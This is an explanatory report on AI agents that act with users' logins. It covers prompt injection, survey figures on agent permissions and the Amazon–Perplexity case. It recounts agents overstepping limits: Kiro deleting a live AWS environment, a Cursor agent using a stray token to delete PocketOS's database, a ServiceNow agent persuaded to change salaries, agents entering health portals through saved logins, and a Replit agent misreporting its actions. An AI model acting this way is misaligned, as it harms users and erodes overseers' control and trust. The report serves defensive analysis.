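
Only a user of Hardy's compiler could mislead it, and only by choosing a file name. An AI agent reads web pages, emails and documents, and chooses its next action partly based on what they contain. Anyone who can add text to something the agent reads can therefore try to give it instructions, an attack called prompt injection.

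In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's AI system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can treat input strictly as data. A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV.

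David C calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Training models and carefully marking outside text make attacks harder. Anthropic has Claude in Chrome wait for approval before making purchases or taking irreversible actions, but concedes that its protections aren't foolproof and advises users to avoid using it for banking or health records.

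The damage an attack can do depends on the agent's permissions. David C says the worst case is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. In a browser, those tools may reach every site where the user is signed in.

David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that had read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger may do. The rule is sound, but applied strictly, it would stop an agent that had read the shop's page from spending the customer's money there, even though the customer wanted it to.

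Delegation doesn't prevent the confusion either. A hidden instruction on the shop's page could still make agent 82 buy the wrong printer, but not a $900 desk, because grant 19 has a $200 limit.

### The case for inheritance

Despite these problems, letting an agent act as its user has advantages, mainly that nobody has to build anything. Anthropic advertises that Claude in Chrome can use internal tools, old portals and invoice systems that have no API (an interface for other programs), and the owners of such systems may never add one. For many tasks, the practical alternative to letting the agent use a person's login is doing the work by hand.

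When an agent inherits a user's permissions, existing permission rules also apply to it from the first day. An employee who can't open the payroll folder can't open it through an agent that uses the employee's login, whereas an agent with a broad service account might fetch the contents for anyone who asks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who see its output, and inheritance does this automatically. When the company closes a departing employee's account, the agent's access through that account ends too.

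Setting up a separate identity for an agent takes work. Baron asked respondents how long it takes to implement and maintain authentication for a typical agent. 17% said less than a day, 23% one to three days, 20% four to ten days and 7% longer, while 32% didn't know. Baron suggests that this effort may lead teams to use shared accounts and inherited permissions.

The standards are also incomplete. In the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds that existing specifications provide the parts for recording who acts for whom, but no consistent way to use them across organisations. This gap matters less inside a single company. South judges that current tools work well when one organisation controls all the systems and the agent works while its user waits. Moore likewise thinks that the standards already exist and that the main thing companies lack is the configuration.

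The strongest argument for inheritance is that existing rules keep working, but those rules often allow much more access than people use. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports a survey by Syskit, which sells software for managing access to Microsoft 365. In the survey, 41% of organisations left SharePoint sites, which hold shared documents, open to all staff, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". An employee might never have come across an old salary spreadsheet on such a site, but an AI assistant that searches everything the employee is allowed to open can include its contents in an answer.

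Companies could narrow an agent's access once they know what it needs, but they don't want to break an agent that has become useful. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says in Zorz (2026), *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, that organisations plan to narrow it later, "but that day rarely comes".

### How common is it?

Most of the available figures come from surveys paid for by companies that sell a remedy. Baron's survey is the most detailed. For it, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, questioned 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

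Asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, 31% of respondents said that agents operate under a human user's identity, 43% named a shared or generic service account, 52% an application or workload identity (one for a piece of software) and 36% a dedicated identity for the agent. Respondents could choose several answers, so the 31% is the share of organisations whose agents use a human user's identity at least sometimes, not the share of agents that do so. On a separate question, 52% said that agents sometimes or often inherit access intended for a human or another system.

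The survey's best-known number is less reliable. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 68% can't clearly tell AI agents from humans, but this includes everyone who didn't answer "very clearly", even those who were unsure or could tell them apart fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that started them.

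Syskit surveyed 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees, and only 9% let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it. Syskit's narrower wording probably explains much of the gap between this figure and Baron's 31%, since an agent that used part of an employee's access would count towards Baron's figure but not Syskit's. Only 22% of Syskit's respondents had a formal policy on what agents may access, and 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions before introducing AI tools.

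Wording made a similar difference in the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz describes, which appears to be Illumio's. Of those surveyed, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, but 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a study commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, found that 53% of organisations reported agents exceeding their intended permissions. An agent that inherits its owner's permissions can do more than the owner intended while staying within what the account allows, so an ordinary permission check won't stop it.

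These surveys questioned only organisations. Agents probably inherit a person's permissions more often when individuals let them into personal email, shop or bank accounts, because the browser products sold to consumers work through the user's own logins.

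## What went wrong when agents acted with a person's permissions?

In the best-documented cases, an agent ran a command that its user's credential allowed but the user had not asked for. The service carried it out because nothing about the request was irregular. The safeguards that might have stopped it applied only to people or relied on a person hesitating. Amazon and the hosting company Railway have since adopted stricter rules that don't depend on recognising agents. These cases illustrate how harm happens but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

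### Kiro at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to analyse their cloud spending. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, cites four people familiar with the matter who said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" the software ran on, and that the service was interrupted for 13 hours. This is a normal way to repair a test system, but a bad way to repair one that customers are using.

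According to The Decoder's summary of the report, Kiro had an engineer's permissions, and nobody gave the second approval that such changes usually need. AWS's systems therefore treated Kiro as an engineer. Letting engineers delete a live system is tolerable partly because they rarely want to and a colleague normally reviews the change first.

An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro also asks for authorization by default before taking any action. Either the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had changed that setting, and neither side has said which. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervention, which suggests that nobody was reviewing each step.

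Amazon replied the same day in a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a "misconfigured role", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. According to GeekWire, the region is in mainland China.

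The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon accepts that Kiro was in use, though Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes it as calling this a "coincidence". Its published reply doesn't deny that Kiro chose the deletion or say how long the outage lasted, although a spokesperson called the event "brief" in a Reuters story republished in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. Amazon also called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false", but then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the remaining dispute about that event is which part of the company had the problem.

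They disagree about the cause. Amazon is right that the role would have let a script or a person delete the environment, but a script would have done so only if somebody had written the deletion into it, whereas Kiro chose this repair itself. Either a narrower role or a more cautious agent would have prevented the outage, so "user error" and "AI error" can both be accurate. Choosing between them mostly assigns blame, and Amazon has a reason to prefer "user error" because it sells coding agents.

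Afterwards, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. If a second approval was already usual in December, software presumably did not enforce it. The Stack points out that Amazon has not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A review by another agent with the same permissions would be a much weaker safeguard than a review by a colleague.

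### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is founder Jer Crane's first-hand account of how the company lost its database. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a part of the system set aside for testing. It found a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

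The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway one request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, apparently along with its backups. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

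Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's API checked the token, found it valid and ran the deletion, so the agent "got the same answer a CI job would have". A CI job is a program that automatically tests and releases software when developers change the code.

A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted it immediately and offered no undo. Scripts have less need of an undo period than people, who make slips, because somebody decides in advance what a script will delete and can test it first. The agent composed its command just before sending it, so the command could be as wrong as a person's misclick, but the API treated it like one from a tested script.

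Even a perfect bot detector would not have helped, because Railway expected automated requests at its API. A rate limit would not have helped either, because a single request did all the damage.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, but concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A token for managing the live site's domains would presumably need access to the live environment, so limiting it to that environment might still have left it able to delete the database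 there.

A separate identity for the agent would not have been enough while it could read a more powerful token from a file. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for agents' credentials, draws four kinds of failure from five incidents:

- Programs on the same machine can read the secrets.
- The safeguards run inside the agent they are meant to restrain.
- Credentials allow more than the task requires.
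- Services can't tell the agent's actions from its user's.

The PocketOS deletion arguably involved all four. The agent's internal safeguards were written instructions in Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules, and nothing enforced them.

Crane also complains that Railway never warned that the volume held production data. Some evidence suggests that such a warning works on agents. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and gave the same kinds of task to five AI models. When they followed each tool's output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, and to 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%.

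Crane wrote his account before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. On 27 April he announced that it had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The permanent loss was therefore much smaller than the first reports implied, but the rental firms still went a weekend without current records.

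Railway changed its API so that every deletion waits 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it. It also delays the deletion of backups. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the loss, so with this delay PocketOS could probably have been running again the same afternoon. The delay would not help a customer who didn't notice the loss within 48 hours. But it protects against mistakes by scripts and employees as well as agents, and Railway doesn't need to know which one sent the request.

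### Persuasion, lost instructions and saved logins

*ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) describes a 2025 security test at ServiceNow, which sells software for running company departments. In the test, the company's own team talked an agent built for routine HR requests into changing employees' salaries. The account is second-hand, from an interview that Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, gave to Analytics India Magazine.

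The agent was not supposed to change salaries, but it had access to a function that could write to the pay database. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, because nothing checked whether the person talking to the agent was allowed to change salaries. Cross recommends read-only access to leave balances for an agent that answers questions about leave, and human approval for any change to financial records.

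*aiAuthZ* (2026) summarises a study called *Agents of Chaos*, in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, files and persistent memory. In some of the study's 11 cases, agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, and in others somebody faked an identity.

An agent can also start with the right instructions and lose them. Wang, Alam and colleagues describe an OpenClaw assistant whose user had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. When the assistant condensed its record of the conversation to save space, it lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. The instruction had not removed the assistant's permission to delete emails from the mailbox.

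An agent can use a saved login to go places its task doesn't require. An OpenAI agent got into several of the Australian government's health portals, including one for Medicare statistics, and the government began investigating in September 2026. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated this offline, and the five models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. The models never did so in the 30 runs where the researchers had removed the suspected cause.

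### The limits of incident reports

Crane's account doesn't show how often agents' deletions on Railway go wrong, and few people publish posts about agents that deleted the right volume. One disaster would be alarming if agents had carried out a thousand deletions there by April 2026, but it would be very rare if they had carried out ten million.

Collecting more cases doesn't supply the missing number. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public disclosures about agents and similar systems, and warn that the catalogue can't be used to estimate failure rates. They note that "controls that hold are seldom reported". For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish how any safeguard performed. The share of records that involve actual harm depends almost entirely on how the event became public:

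| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Flaw or threat disclosed by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involved actual harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. This comparison can mislead because most of the assistant records are disclosed flaws and demonstrations. When only attacks in real use and failures without an attacker are counted, 30 of 33 records about autonomous agents involved actual harm, as did 6 of 7 about assistants, so the gap nearly disappears. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

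Wang, Alam and colleagues found a similar split between what researchers demonstrate and what victims report. Of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 used prompt injection. Of 72 incidents that did real harm, 2 involved prompt injection and 62 had no attacker. Kiro and PocketOS fit this pattern, since the reported events included no malicious instructions for a filter to block. Attacks may cause a larger share of harmful incidents than these figures show, because a victim whose agent follows a hidden instruction may see only ordinary actions in the log.

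In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. Reports blamed the use of one database for both development and the live site. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested this explanation by rebuilding the set-up, and the models wiped the live records in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database, the live records remained intact in all 15 runs.

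Across all the replications, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause present and in at most 1% without it. These rates come from situations where an agent had already failed once, so they don't show how often agents meet such situations. The study reproduced the reported harm in 96 of 108 replications (89%), but in 39 of those 96, the harm appeared only after the researchers had tried older or weaker models or adjusted the replication.

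The incident reports contain many errors. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 incident records against more detailed sources and had to correct 76, usually a number, a date or the name of a model. Another two conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* appears to be about the same show. Corrections may not reach the databases. The AI-generated summary for *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's public monitor, reports "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery.

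Almost everyone who describes an incident has an interest in how others see it. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his account, which blames Cursor and Railway. Railway emphasises that the right kind of token was available. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that ServiceNow, which sells a product for controlling agents, wants to be the "kill switch".

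In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, until somebody removed the reference before a meeting. CNBC and the Financial Times had both seen internal documents, according to another Fortune (2026) article. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that in this case an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A log of that incident would correctly identify the engineer but omit the agent's role.

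The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than any of these. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken the rules it was given. But a language model generates such an answer afterwards from the text in its context, which by then included the rules and an angry customer's question. That text makes an apology likely, whatever caused the deletion.

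In its confession, the agent seems to admit too much, because the rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's API. Agents can also admit too little, as the Replit agent did when it misreported its actions. For this reason, Wang, Alam and colleagues ignored what the agents said about their own actions and had a program inspect the files, databases and sent mail after each run. Railway's record of the request can likewise show that the agent sent the deletion and which token it used, but not why it chose to delete anything.

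## May a service shut out an agent that its user has let in?

Some services refuse all outside agents, even when the account holder has asked one for help. The leading US court ruling leaves them free to do so. In August 2026 a federal appeals court made it harder for Amazon to use anti-hacking law against the maker of a shopping agent, but did not require Amazon to admit the agent. By October several large US banks were restricting agents in their customers' accounts. Legal questions aside, the case for refusing an agent is strongest when it hides what it is or can move money.

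### Amazon's lawsuit

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional AI agent, which the courts call the Assistant. A customer logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find and buy something there. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow this. Perplexity went ahead and chose not to identify the Assistant in its user-agent string. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, Amazon argued that a string identifying the Assistant would have let it block the agent.

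Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, after technical blocks and a formal warning letter had failed. Its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), called Perplexity's conduct a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick". Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and on a similar Californian law. The CFAA required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

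On 9 March 2026 district court judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while a case is going on. Chesney considered it a close question, but found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order would have barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and made it destroy the data they had collected. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

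### How Comet buys a printer

The appeal turned on which computers talk to each other. Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to buy a $180 printer. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the process, which amounts to a loop:

1. Comet, running on the customer's computer, requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon's server sends it.
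2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with what the customer asked for.
3. Perplexity's servers analyse the screenshot and send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular printer.
4. The Assistant clicks, and Comet sends the resulting request to Amazon from the customer's logged-in session.

Amazon's servers exchange messages only with the customer's computer. Perplexity's servers never contact them, although they choose what the customer's computer does next.

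### Who "accessed" Amazon

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The judges found that Perplexity itself did not communicate with Amazon's servers. They also decided that the customer accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, rather than Perplexity doing so with the Assistant as its tool. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system, and the judges held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The Assistant couldn't be the one that accessed Amazon either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" does so, and the judges read that word as meaning a person.

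The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused. The CFAA carries criminal as well as civil penalties, and they feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using the Assistant.

The result matches Amazon's own records, which would name the customer as the buyer. But even if the Assistant is a tool, it could be the customer's or Perplexity's, because the customer sets the goal while Perplexity's servers determine the clicks. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could also say that the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group,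 later argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant.

Earlier cases support different answers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Chesney had relied on, the Ninth Circuit held liable a company whose own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a lower court did not treat a browser extension as accessing Meta's servers when it only collected data Meta had already sent to the user. The Assistant does more than BrandTotal's extension, but Perplexity's servers interact less directly with Amazon than Power Ventures' did with Facebook.

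Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, adds two more comparisons in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In a case about video recorders run as an online service, a court held that the users made the copies because they pressed the button. But Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG. As Goldman understands it, RMG supplied ticket brokers with buying software and continued to help them run it. He expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's maker does, and he expects the point at which the maker becomes legally responsible to be unclear.

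The ruling gives the most protection to agents that run in the user's own browser, which are the hardest for services to detect. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns of greater legal risk for agents that don't relay their messages through the user's computer. OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests, which helps services identify it, but OpenAI may be more exposed to a claim like Amazon's than Perplexity was.

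### What Amazon can still do

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent in. Chesney had held that it was not, but the appeals judges did not need to rule on this because they found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. They also judged only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and a footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service.

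| Amazon's options | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Block the agent technically | Unaffected, if Amazon can recognise the agent |
| Enforce its terms of service against customers | Still available |
| Sue the agent's maker under contract or tort law | Open |
| Sue under the CFAA over an agent that works like Comet's | Unlikely to succeed in the Ninth Circuit |
| Sue under the CFAA over an agent whose maker's servers contact Amazon directly | Open, and riskier for the maker |

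Tort law covers wrongs such as interfering with somebody's property or causing a customer to break a contract. A similar dispute, between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, shows how much these other claims can matter. The Ninth Circuit held that hiQ had not broken the CFAA by copying public LinkedIn pages, but the lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

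On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the continuing case on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with data from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depends on how Comet's computers communicate, so new evidence about that could change the result.

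Amazon kept blocking agents after its legal defeat, which removed one way of punishing an agent that gets past the block but did not change the company's default. Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and on 20 September, less than seven weeks after the ruling, Amazon began to block the agent. Customers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms they had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

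### The banks' restrictions

Three weeks later, JPMorgan decided that it would not give just any outside agent direct access to customers' accounts (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). It blocks some services that rely on shared logins, but supports read access through open-banking connections. In a typical open-banking connection, the customer logs in at the bank and approves the sharing, and the bank then gives the outside company a token for reading certain data, so the company never needs the password. This is close to delegation, although the token may name only the company and not the agent that uses the data. JPMorgan therefore objects mainly to agents that act as the customer, especially to move money.

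Other banks have taken similar steps. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes restrictions at several major banks, and *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (Radar Digital, 2026) names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi alongside JPMorgan. Radar Digital is a minor outlet, so its list is weaker evidence than JPMorgan's own statements, and the other banks' policies may differ from JPMorgan's.

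The reports of misbehaving agents describe two different faults. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes agents that entered accounts or even tried to make transactions in breach of policy. Axios's unverified report describes agents that exceeded their customers' instructions. An agent that pays the plumber exactly as its user asked may still break the bank's policy. A bank can detect a breach of its policy by itself, but to establish that an agent exceeded its instructions, it would normally need to hear from the customer or see the agent's records.

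Scalable Capital instead set limits by action, letting AI assistants prepare trades for the user's approval but not move money. A misled assistant could still propose a bad investment, and a user who approved it without reading could lose money, but the assistant could not send the user's savings to a thief. Customers of both banks would still have to send the plumber the $400 themselves.

### The right to a helper

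Perplexity mainly argues that customers may choose who helps them. In a post that Payments Dive quotes, Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in a customer's "right to hire labor". If a customer may ask a friend to order a printer, it seems odd that the customer may not ask a program. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, holds that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant.

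Amazon responds with a different comparison, to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. It wants shopping agents to do the same. Neither comparison fits perfectly. The Assistant uses the customer's own account, as a friend might, while a delivery app usually deals with the restaurant under its own name. But a friend helps one customer at a time, and an agent company may send a shop thousands of customers.

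The comparison with human helpers also supports a duty to disclose an agent, even if users have a right to choose one. Someone who manages an elderly parent's account usually registers with the bank instead of logging in as the parent, so the bank knows who is acting and can set limits.

Amazon asks agents both to identify themselves and to leave when told. The first demand is easier to defend, because identification lets a service set suitable limits, investigate mistakes and warn customers. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because Amazon could have blocked the Assistant with a simple rule if Perplexity had identified it. A service that promised to admit identified agents for at least some tasks would have a much better case against agents that hide their identity.

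### Competition, research and accessibility

Perplexity also accuses Amazon of protecting its revenue, saying that Amazon cares more about showing customers advertisements and sponsored results than about making shopping easier (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations and so give customers a worse experience. Both companies may be describing the same behaviour, an agent going straight to a product. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the Muse dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

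The Ninth Circuit was not persuaded that the worse experience harmed Amazon much, because users would blame the Assistant they had chosen. It added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". This reasoning supports letting customers decide whether an agent shops well. It doesn't show that Amazon's motives are anticompetitive, and Perplexity has its own commercial reasons for wanting access. A shop can also reply that customers who prefer agents may go elsewhere, but that reply is weaker for a very large shop, or for a bank that holds a customer's mortgage and salary account.

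The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argued in a joint brief that if a platform's objection were enough to turn access that a user has allowed into hacking, the platform could stop investigations of itself by threatening prosecution. Journalists and researchers study online platforms with scrapers and browser extensions, and often rely on volunteers who give these tools access to their accounts. This is a strong reason to read the CFAA narrowly, but it concerns punishment and does not establish that a platform must let the tools in.

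Accessibility is a better argument for requiring services to admit agents. For a customer who can't use a mouse or follow a crowded page, an agent may be the only practical way to use a service alone. In that case, refusing the agent amounts to refusing the customer. If the service offers telephone support or works with screen readers, and these meet the same need, refusing the agent does little harm. Otherwise, the service would need to show that the agent creates a risk it can't reduce by other means, such as a spending limit. That would be hard to show when the agent is only reading a bank balance or searching for a printer.

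### Security and liability

Part of Amazon's security argument is that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which Meta keeps in secure storage for the agent to use. Perplexity says that Comet keeps Amazon credentials on the customer's device. Neither safeguard limits what the agent can do after login. Comet also sends screenshots to Perplexity, and a screenshot of a logged-in page can contain an address or a list of past orders.

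The judges found Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity harm limited. That finding concerned only the evidence Amazon presented, so it has little bearing on agents in a bank. Prompt injection is a danger there too, and a wrong transfer may be harder to reverse than an unwanted purchase. Even so, if the bank can offer a restricted connection, the risk is a better reason to limit what agents can do than to exclude them. Some agents would use the customer's login instead, so the bank would still need limits on the account itself.

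The software association objects that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when the company that operates an agent is liable for what the agent does. The court left this question open, including for tort claims. A bank that might have to refund a bad transfer has a good reason to refuse an agent whose maker accepts no responsibility. That reason would be weaker if the maker agreed to cover losses, which banks could require before admitting an agent.

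Until courts or contracts settle the matter, much of the risk may fall on users. If it is the customer who accesses Amazon, the customer may also be breaking Amazon's terms. Customers who open only their own accounts seem unlikely to face criminal liability, because *Van Buren* held that using permitted information for an improper purpose does not exceed authorised access. A service could still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

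Goldman accepts that services need the power to keep out hostile traffic and that Amazon stated its wishes clearly, but notes that operators tend to claim more control than they need. If every service wrote its own ban on agents and courts enforced them all, a customer comparing printers at ten shops would have to check ten sets of terms before sending an agent to look.

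## How can an agent show what it is and for whom it acts?

An agent acting by delegation can present a signed token that identifies the user and the agent and lists what the user has allowed. Most of the parts exist, but in late 2026 the standards for combining them were mostly drafts. The token helps only if the agent presents it instead of using the user's login.

### A train ticket for at most $80

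In this invented example, Ana asks Trip Agent, a travel company's AI agent, to buy a train ticket for at most $80. Trip Agent doesn't have her password for the rail company's site. It sends her browser, with a request that names Trip Agent, to the rail company's authorization server, which issues tokens. Ana logs in there and reads that Trip Agent wants to search for trains and buy one ticket, for up to $80, before 6 pm.

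When she approves, the server sends back a one-time code, which Trip Agent exchanges for a token. The agent must prove its identity during the exchange, so another program that intercepted the code couldn't use it. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) proposed these steps in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* because the existing token exchange standard mainly serves programs that talk to each other directly and has no built-in way to show users a page asking them to approve a particular agent. In a later version of the draft (IETF, *OAuth 2.0 Extension*), the `requested_actor` field names the agent and `actor_token` carries the proof of its identity.

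Trip Agent's token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "login.rail.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "trip-agent" },
  "aud": "rail.example",
  "scope": "trains:search tickets:buy",
  "max_usd": 80,
  "exp": "18:00",
  "jti": "token-19"
}
```

The `sub` (subject) is the user and the `act` (actor) is the agent. The other fields give the issuer, the intended recipient, the permitted actions, the spending limit, the expiry time and the token's ID. The `max_usd` field is made up, and in a real token the expiry time is in seconds. The server signs the contents, so Trip Agent can't change 80 to 800 without invalidating the signature.

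When Trip Agent orders a $74 ticket, the rail site checks the token's signature, recipient and expiry time, and whether it covers a purchase at that price. The site records the sale under both Ana's name and Trip Agent's. An order for a $95 first-class seat fails, although Ana could buy one with her own login. But a purchase doesn't change the token, so Trip Agent could buy ten $74 tickets, each within the limit. To enforce "one ticket", the site has to record that it has already accepted an order with token-19.

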